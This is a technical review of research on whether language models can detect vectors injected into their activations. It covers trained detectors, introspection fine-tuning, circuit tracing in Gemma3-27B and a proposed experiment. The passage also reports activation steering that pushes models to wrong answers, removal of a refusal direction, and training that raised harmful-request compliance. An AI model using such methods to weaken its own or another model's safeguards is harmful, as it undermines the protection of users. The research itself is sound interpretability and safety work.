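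Dong and colleagues found that sensitivity and the criterion can change separately in a different task, where models judged whether to use a tool. Adding a fixed vector to the activations moved the criterion. Training a model to imitate its own steered copy also moved the criterion, without significantly changing sensitivity. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity. Gemma's bias vector combines features of the first and third methods, because it is a fixed vector trained on correct answers. Its form suggests that it changes the criterion, but doesn't establish that sensitivity stayed constant.

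### Training detectors in seven models

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models directly to report injections. They fine-tuned add-on weights in seven assistant models on 500 concepts, injecting each vector at the last prompt token about two-thirds of the way through the network. They then tested 121 new concepts:

| Model | Detection before | Detection after | Concept named after training |
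|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models reported an injection on the main control trials.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa also worked out what an ideal detector would compute if activations followed a bell curve around an expected value $\mu(x)$ for each prompt:

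$$s=v^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bigl(h-\mu(x)\bigr)$$

Like the Mahalanobis distance, this formula scales the departure from the expected activation by normal variation, but it measures only the departure along the concept vector $v$, so it is a form of anomaly detection tuned to a known direction. The formula predicts that detection rises steeply as injections get stronger, and Gemma 2 9B's detection rate did climb from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

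The trained detectors work only for vectors that resemble those in training. The researchers computed vectors for the same concepts in other ways and gave them all the same length. Detection in Gemma 2 9B closely tracked these vectors' cosine similarity to the training vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The model detected 91% of the vectors from one kind of linear classifier, which had a similarity of 0.86, but only 1% of the vectors along the main axis of variation, which had a similarity of 0.29.

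Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that the model learned to detect certain directions, not anomalies in general. But their training data encouraged this, because an eighth of the examples contained random vectors and trained the model to answer that nothing had been injected. The trained model's 94% success at ignoring random vectors therefore doesn't explain why untrained models ignore them too.

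### Rotation toward a shared direction

In the trained Gemma 2 9B, the changes produced by injecting different concepts become more similar in later layers. The researchers averaged the final-layer changes over the training concepts to get a detection direction. For 18 new concepts, the cosine similarity between the change and this direction rose gradually from about 0.2 at the injection layer to 0.75 at the final layer.

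A linear map plus a constant, $Av+b$, predicted the change at the final layer from the injected vector $v$ with a similarity of 0.85. When the researchers skipped the intermediate layers and added this predicted change to the final layer, the model's probability of reporting a detection was 0.503, compared with 0.502 after a normal injection. Adding the original concept vector there instead gave a probability of only 0.326.

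Some of this convergence is unavoidable. The changes in the final layer must have something in common, because every successful report requires the model to favor words such as "detect" over words such as "No". For "anger", the predicted change strongly raised "Yes" and lowered "No". The gradual rotation shows how the signal travels, but other tasks in which many inputs lead to the same reply would probably produce a similar rotation.

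Attention also contributes, though no small group of heads seems essential. Removing the five most influential heads in any layer changed detection by less than three percentage points. Freezing attention in all layers from 29 to 41 at its uninjected values lowered the detection probability for "anger" from 0.723 to 0.393, close to the 0.348 without an injection.

### Detection without resistance

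Models trained to report injections became easier to steer, although one might expect them to resist better. Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked five models 150 factual questions while injecting vectors that pushed them toward particular wrong answers. Training raised the steering success rate in all five, by amounts ranging from 4.3 points in Qwen 2.5 7B to 25.4 in Gemma 2 9B.

This is partly because the trained models stayed coherent. At the highest steering strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent, and garbled replies don't count as the intended wrong answer. The researchers think the computation that produces the report doesn't feed back in a way that cancels the injected vector. Nothing in the training rewarded the models for cancelling it. The training also weakened safety behavior. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training,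 up from 1%.

### Introspection Fine-Tuning

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, July 2026), from the same team as *Detecting the Disturbance*, uses a different training task that avoids yes-or-no answers. It again reports that injections in Llama 3.1 8B shift the answers to detection and factual questions almost identically. The main text treats this match as a confound, but an appendix interprets it as evidence of genuine sensitivity. The appendix gets the logic backward, because a genuine detector should make the two shifts differ.

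Their method, IFT, trains a model on the team's earlier task of saying which of ten sentences received an injection. The researchers compared concept vectors with random ones, and a fixed injection layer with one chosen at random for each example. Concept vectors at random layers worked best. The table shows accuracy for this version, averaged over many test layers and strengths:

| Model | Before training | After training | Best setting before training |
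|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% | 15.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% | 100% |

Guessing would give 10%. The two larger models could already locate injections perfectly at their best settings, so IFT mainly widened the range of layers and strengths at which they succeeded. The 1B model had been near chance at almost every setting, and IFT seems to have given it an ability it hadn't shown before. When the researchers trained it on random vectors instead, its average reached only 14.9%.

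Hahami and colleagues also claim that the training generalizes to comparing the strengths of two injections, but the evidence is mixed. A version of the 1B model that also learned to name the concept improved from 30.2% to 52.2% accuracy on average, but guessing gives 50%. In its best setting, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, so the skill transfers under some conditions. None of the models learned to say whether an injection had happened.

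### Trained detectors as evidence about untrained models

A successful trained detector shows that the network contains enough information to reveal an injection. This is a weak finding, because the researchers put that information there. Training on labeled examples can create a mechanism that uses the information to detect the injection, whether or not the original model had one.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, which answered at chance when asked whether something had altered their computation. Yet for two of them, a linear classifier applied to their activations detected the alterations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. After fine-tuning on 400 directions, Qwen2.5-7B classified all 200 test trials correctly, half of them with new directions and half with no alteration. The tests of models without this fine-tuning used several kinds of alteration,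 not just concept vectors, so the chance-level results don't contradict the findings on Gemma3-27B.

Even before fine-tuning, Qwen's answers carried a weak signal of whether its activations had been altered. Its yes-or-no answer never changed, but it tended to express less confidence after an alteration. Given one random altered trial and one random unaltered trial, picking the one with lower confidence would identify the altered trial 64.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Fine-tuning may have strengthened the mechanism behind this difference or created a new one.

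Fonseca Rivera and Africa favor the view that training redirects a computation the model already has. A linear map predicts how injected vectors change the final layer of Gemma 2 9B almost as well before training (similarity 0.79) as after it (0.83). But adding the original model's predicted change to the trained model doesn't trigger a report. The two versions may share only a fairly regular way of transforming an added vector in later layers, which doesn't require a detector. The models' detection rates also don't suggest that a detector existed before training. Llama 3 8B had the highest rate before training and the lowest afterward, while Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 90.8%.

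Removing the refusal direction from Gemma3-27B gives much better evidence about the original model than the trained interventions do, because it involves no training on injections. The bias vector gives the next best evidence, since it is small and does not vary with the input, so it cannot contain a detector of its own. However, it changes which late features carry the injection's effect, so a circuit traced with it in place may differ from the one that produces Gemma's ordinary reports. Add-on weights throughout the network, like those in IFT and the seven-model study, give the weakest evidence because they can create new computations at many layers.

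## Testing the hypotheses by tracing circuits in open models

Macar and colleagues traced MLP features in Gemma3-27B, while Zou and colleagues traced attention heads in three smaller models. The two studies also used different injection sites and questions. To compare their explanations fairly, researchers need to follow an injection through a single model, from the added vector to the answer. Circuit tracing is the most developed method for this. It requires the model's weights and activations, so researchers outside the AI companies can use it only on open-weight models.

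### From a prompt to an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) starts by replacing a model's MLP layers with transcoders. The researchers prefer cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement kept the original's most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts, though these excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, they add back the transcoders' errors as fixed "error nodes", which makes the output match the original model's exactly.

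The next step is to compute how much each feature contributes to the others. The researchers freeze the attention weights and the rescaling at the values they had on that prompt, so that everything between one feature's output and another's input is linear. If $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to a later one, its contribution is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

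The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active only if that total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature that promotes "No" receives 10 from the text of the question, 1 from an error node and −3 for each unit of an earlier feature's activation. If the earlier feature's activation is 2, the total is 5. If an injection raises that activation to 4, the total falls to −1 and the "No" feature turns off.

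The full map of contributions, called an attribution graph, can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They ignore the signs of the edges, scale each node's inputs to sum to 1, and write the result as a matrix $M$. Adding up the paths of every length gives each node's total influence:

$$B=M+M^2+M^3+\cdots=(I-M)^{-1}-I$$

Keeping only the nodes and edges that most influence the output typically removes 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behavior.

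The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to change features in the original model and check for the predicted effects. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed separate paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the right size but the last digit of 9 + 9. The match isn't always exact, since suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, while 6 + 6 predicts 92.

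Across many pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. The agreement gets worse as the features get more layers apart, because differences between the replacement model and the original compound at each layer. This matters for an injection at layer 37 of Gemma3-27B, whose effects pass through up to 24 more layers before the answer.

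### The tools available for Gemma

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced a public version of the method. The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes attribution graphs, displays them in a browser and lets users set features to chosen values. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, later published replications and extensions by researchers from five organizations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The site's page for the assistant version of Gemma 3 27B now lets users generate new graphs.

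*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides the transcoders for this model. They cover every layer of Gemma 3 at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer transcoders exist only for the two smallest. A graph for the 27-billion-parameter model therefore has to use a separate transcoder for each layer. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, cross-layer transcoders traced 61% of the influence on the output back to the words of the prompt, while per-layer transcoders traced 37%. In both cases, the rest came from error nodes, which have no explanation.

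A standard graph also has no source that represents a vector that a researcher adds halfway through the network. Its only sources are the input tokens, the active features and the errors. It leaves out inactive features, so a gate that an injection had completely silenced would be missing. Ameisen and colleagues met the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where "can't answer" features are active by default and features for familiar names switch them off. They found the silenced features by comparing prompts with familiar and unfamiliar names.

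### Dividing up the effect of an injection

Macar and colleagues developed a variant called steering attribution, which starts from the strength of the injection instead of the words of the prompt. Let $\alpha$ be the strength and $g$ the result to explain, such as the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits. For the features at one layer,

$$\frac{dg}{d\alpha}=\sum_f\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_f}\,\frac{\partial a_f}{\partial\alpha}+\text{error term}$$

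The sum runs over token positions as well as features. The first factor measures how much a feature affects the answer, and the second measures how much the injection affects the feature. A feature scores highly only if both are large. A feature for baking might respond strongly to an injection of "bread" without affecting the answer, and a feature for question marks might affect the answer without responding to the injection.

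Both factors change as the injection gets stronger, so the researchers add up their product over the whole range from zero to the chosen strength $\alpha^*$:

$$NI_f=\frac{1}{\Delta g}\int_0^{\alpha^*}\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_f}\,\frac{\partial a_f}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\Delta g$ is the total change in the gap, so $NI_f$, the feature's node importance, is its share of the effect.

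The toy version of Gemma's circuit shows why the integral is necessary. A carrier becomes active once the injection $x$ passes 1, and it silences the gate by the time $x$ reaches 4. A slightly stronger injection changes nothing at $x=0$, where the carrier is inactive, or at $x=5$, where the gate is already silent. Measuring at either point would therefore make both features seem irrelevant, although together they raise the gap from −6 to 3. The integral gives each an importance of 1, because the whole effect passes first through the carrier and then through the gate. Adding the two scores would count the effect twice, so the shares add up to 1 only within a set of features that the effect passes through once.

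The edges of the graph use the same idea. For an earlier feature $u$ and a later feature $d$, the weight is

$$EW_{u\to d}=\frac{1}{\Delta g}\int_0^{\alpha^*}\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_d}\,\frac{\partial a_d}{\partial a_u}\,\frac{\partial a_u}{\partial\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Scoring all the features takes only about as much computation as four forward passes for each strength sampled, however many features there are. Computing edges takes more, so the researchers do it only for the most important nodes. The integral is also meant to handle changes in attention weights, which standard graphs hold fixed.

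### The graph for "bread"

Gemma detected "bread" on 91% of trials. In the graph for "bread", the injection at layer 37 reaches features related to food and features unrelated to bread. These feed into evidence carriers in the next layers, and many paths converge on L45 F9959, the gate feature that had already ranked first.

This result is only partly independent confirmation of the gate's role, although Macar and colleagues call it independent. The two calculations could have disagreed, because the original ranking used only a feature's direct effect on the output, while steering attribution also counts effects through later layers and requires the feature to respond to the injection. But both use the same transcoders on the same model, so a fault in the transcoders could distort both results.

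The researchers drew a second graph with their trained bias vector in place. One path in it starts at a feature for food preferences and meals, passes through features for grammatical clauses and for the start of an answer, and ends at a feature for words that come before a "yes". This path seems to show a concept gradually turning into an affirmative answer in the modified model. It is weak evidence about how the unmodified model reports an injection, because resetting the features that most strongly promote "Yes" in ordinary Gemma made no meaningful difference to detection.

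### What each hypothesis predicts

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for a test of introspection: the model must not be able to solve it from clues in the input, and rival explanations must predict different results. They found that an earlier kind of test, in which models predict labels derived from their own hidden states, fails the first condition because classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. Injecting activations while keeping the text fixed meets the first condition by design, but whether it meets the second depends on which tests researchers run.

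| Test | Weakened "No" | Comparison with context | MLP gate features | Attention heads | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions during injection | "No" weakens there too | No effect | "No" holds, though gates may fall | No firm prediction | Partly done: no gate recordings |
| Random vectors of equal length | As many reports as for concepts | Depends on which directions the detector covers | Few reports, because gates stay active | Few reports, because heads respond weakly | Done, with mixed results for location |
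| Reversed vectors | Both directions work | Both work if the detector measures distance | Gates fall for both | Usually only one works | Partly done: not for attention |
| Odd prompt without injection | No reports | None if the text accounts for the unusual state | Reports if the text activates carriers | No firm prediction | Partly done: answers only |
| Injection at one earlier position | Few reports, no correct location | Works if a mismatch signal can travel | Works only if attention delivers the signal | Works through particular heads | Partly done: no gate features |
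| Attention frozen, injection where the model answers | Reports continue | No firm prediction | Reports continue | Reports fall | Partly done: one layer at a time |
| Gate features reset | Some drop | Some drop | Most reports disappear | Little effect if heads bypass the gates | Done in Gemma3-27B |
| Gate features and gate heads reset in one model | No special role for either | No firm prediction | Features matter | Heads matter | Not done |

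The first column assumes that any large disturbance weakens "No". The hypothesis of several narrow circuits predicts that different tasks will depend on different components, such as gate features for yes-or-no detection and heads for naming a position. It has no column because it doesn't predict a particular result for any row. Testing it requires running the same rows on several tasks in one model.

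In Qwen3-4B, easily located concepts raised the attention score at the token after the altered word by 1.70 on average. If reversing the vector reversed the change in the key, the score would fall by 1.70, and a token that started with 10% of the attention would drop to 2%. Heads that detected "bread" should then mostly fail to detect "minus bread". MLP layers before these heads could remove this difference between the two vectors by responding to both directions, as the carriers in Gemma seem to. Testing this would only require changing the vector's sign in Zou and colleagues' code.

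### An experiment on both explanations

The most useful missing test is the last row. Gemma3-27B is the natural choice, because it detects injections without special training and researchers have already identified its gate features. The experiment should keep the text and the question the same and vary only where the vector goes:

- **Answer site:** add the vector only at the last token of the prompt, where the model chooses how to begin its reply.
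- **Earlier site:** add it only to one word in the first turn, so that attention has to carry its effects forward.

Both injections would go in at layer 37, at strengths chosen in a pilot so that each produces reports on about 40% of trials. The earlier site may not work at that depth, because late injections were hard to locate in Llama 3.1 8B. In that case, both sites could move to layer 29. Macar and colleagues found that the layer-45 MLP also mattered most for injections at that layer.

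The gate features are already known, but finding the heads would require a new search. The search should follow Zou and colleagues by training a separate mask for each site to select 32 heads jointly. Gemma has 32 heads per layer, so the 24 layers after the injection contain 768 candidates. Macar and colleagues' 500 concepts could be split into 300 for choosing the heads, 100 for checking the choice and 100 for the final test.

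On the test concepts, the researchers would measure detection after each of these changes at the last prompt token:

1. Leave everything as it is.
2. Reset the 200 gate features to their values without an injection.
3. Reset the 32 heads.
4. Reset both groups.
5. Reset the heads but set the gate features to their values from the injected run.
6. Freeze the outputs of all attention layers after the injection at their uninjected values.
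7. Reset 200 random features whose activations change by similar amounts.
8. Reset 32 random heads from the same layers.

The fifth change tests whether the heads come before the gate features in the circuit. If the heads work by suppressing the gate features, suppressing those features directly should restore the reports. When the vector is injected at the earlier site, the sixth change must remove detection entirely, because it blocks the only route from the vector to the answer. If any detection remains, there is a mistake in the code.

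The main measurement should be the log-odds that the reply begins with "No". Gemma's published denials all start that way, while its successful reports have varied openings, such as "Yes" and "Oh wow". This measurement needs no judge and avoids a rigid answer format, which suppresses detection in Gemma. The researchers should also record the gate features after every change, repeat the measurement on factual questions, and read a sample of full replies to check that a weaker "No" leads to a report rather than nonsense.

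Before running the final test, they should decide what counts as a large effect, such as losing more than half of the injection's effect on the log-odds. The following results would then count against each explanation:

| Result | What it would refute |
|---|---|
| Freezing attention removes most detection at the answer site | The MLP layers can detect an injection there without help from attention |
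| Resetting the gate features does no more than resetting random ones at the earlier site | The gate features are a common last step for injections at either site |
| No group of 32 heads does better than random groups at the earlier site | A small group of heads controls whether the model reports a change |
| Resetting the heads removes reports at the earlier site, but the gate features stay quiet | The heads act by quieting the gate features |

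The most likely outcome is probably that both groups matter at the earlier site and only the gate features matter at the answer site, which would make the two groups stages of one process. Finding a group of heads that matters at the answer site would be surprising and interesting, because resetting attention layers one at a time could have missed it.

Tracing these circuits takes modest hardware. Zou and colleagues ran all their experiments on one machine with eight NVIDIA A40 graphics processors, each with 48 gigabytes of memory. Gemma's 27 billion parameters take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, so one copy needs two processors and the machine can hold four copies. The 200 gate features add a few megabytes, since computing their activations doesn't require loading the rest of the transcoders.

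A 200-token prompt takes roughly $2\times27\text{ billion}\times200\approx10^{13}$ operations. The final test needs 16,000 passes, covering 100 concepts, ten versions of the prompt, two sites and eight changes. At a fifth of one processor's peak speed, a single pair of processors would finish these in under two hours. Training four masks, two for each site, on 40,000 prompts each would occupy the whole machine for about half a day. Even with pilots and mistakes, the experiment should take only days.

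### Where tracing can go wrong

McDougall and colleagues trained the transcoders on normal activations, first from text like Gemma's pretraining data, then from ordinary user prompts and Gemma's replies to adapt them to the assistant version. An injected vector may produce activations unlike any in that training data. Ameisen and colleagues give an example with unusual input, a request to Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from.

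Researchers can check for this by measuring the transcoders' error at each injection strength. If the error rises sharply at the strengths where Gemma reports injections, the features poorly describe what the MLP layers do there. Macar and colleagues' interventions are less vulnerable to this error than their graphs, because the interventions add a correction to the real MLP output instead of replacing it with the transcoder's version.

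Standard graphs also treat attention weights as frozen, so they don't explain why a head attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer to a feature active on the text after "(B)", but it didn't explain how the model had picked out that option, because the choice happened in the attention weights. Zou and colleagues' ten-word task has much the same form. A standard graph would show the router heads copying a label from the right place but not why they attended there. It should explain the gate heads better, because they work mainly by passing on altered content.

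Tests that remove one component at a time can miss backup components, because the others keep working. A joint search can find them, but with hundreds of heads to choose from, it can also find a group that simply pushes the model toward the desired answer. The heads it finds therefore need to be tested on new concepts and compared with random groups of heads.

Language models that grade replies also make errors. Suppose a judge misses 10% of real reports and wrongly counts 3% of denials as reports. A true detection rate of 40% would appear as 37.8%, and a true rate of 10% as 11.7%, so a 30-point drop would look like a 26-point drop. Constant errors like these mostly make effects look smaller. An intervention that changes the judge's error rate is a more serious problem. If garbled replies led the judge to miss half of the real reports, detection would appear to fall from 37.8% to 21.8% even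 though the true rate was still 40%. Reading the logits removes the need for a judge, but a researcher still has to show that the logits predict what the model goes on to say.

### From open models to Claude

A circuit found in Gemma shows that a transformer can report injected activations without a general faculty for observing its own states. Claude's reports alone therefore can't establish that it has one. If a narrow circuit and a general faculty would both produce reports on 20% of trials, observing that rate doesn't favor either explanation.

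There are some reasons to think Claude uses a circuit like Gemma's, although the Gemma results alone don't show that it does. In both models, random vectors do badly and reversed vectors can work. Training against refusals also seems to help versions of Claude, much as removing the refusal direction helps Gemma. Claude 3.5 Haiku's "can't answer" features resemble the gates in that they are on by default and other features switch them off. But that circuit concerns familiar names and known answers, so it shows only that training can produce this kind of circuit in a Claude model.

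There are also reasons to doubt that findings from open models apply to Claude. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns, which Gemma often missed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that performance varies in complicated ways between Claude models and depends on post-training. OLMo's results also changed sharply from one training stage to the next, so a circuit traced in one model is weak evidence about another company's model. Finding the same mechanism in several independently trained families would be better evidence. Researchers have found the attention heads in three families, but on a task quite different from Claude's. The gate features fit Claude's task better, though they have been traced only in Gemma.

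Philosopher Derek Shiller reviewed the field for Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, in a report published on December 4, 2026. He repeated earlier experiments and examined how models' accurate reports relate to denials that come from their idea of themselves as AIs without mental states. He concludes that the most plausible candidates for real introspection are models that nobody outside the leading companies can test directly. He argues that other factors can explain much of the similar behavior in open models, so it is up to researchers with special access to show that their models are different.

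This is a reasonable rule about who should provide the evidence, but it rests on Shiller's assumption that we shouldn't take for granted that current training is likely to produce introspection. Someone who already expected training to produce it would place the burden differently. The rule also isn't evidence about Claude, which could have the same mechanisms as Gemma, or better ones, even though few tests have been published. The results from open models don't all support the deflationary view either, since several of these models respond far more selectively than a general weakening of "No" could explain.

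Anthropic could do much to meet the challenge because it has already applied these methods to its own models. Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The easiest useful test doesn't need transcoders. Lindsey reported how often Claude answered "yes" to unrelated questions during an injection, but not how far the logits moved. Anthropic could publish those logits for Opus 4.1, using factual questions that have the same gap between "Yes" and "No" before the injection as the question about injection does. If the gap moved as far on the factual questions as on the injection question, Claude's detections would look much like the yes-or-no answers of Llama 3.1 8B. If it hardly moved on the factual questions, a general weakening of "No" could no longer explain Claude's reports.
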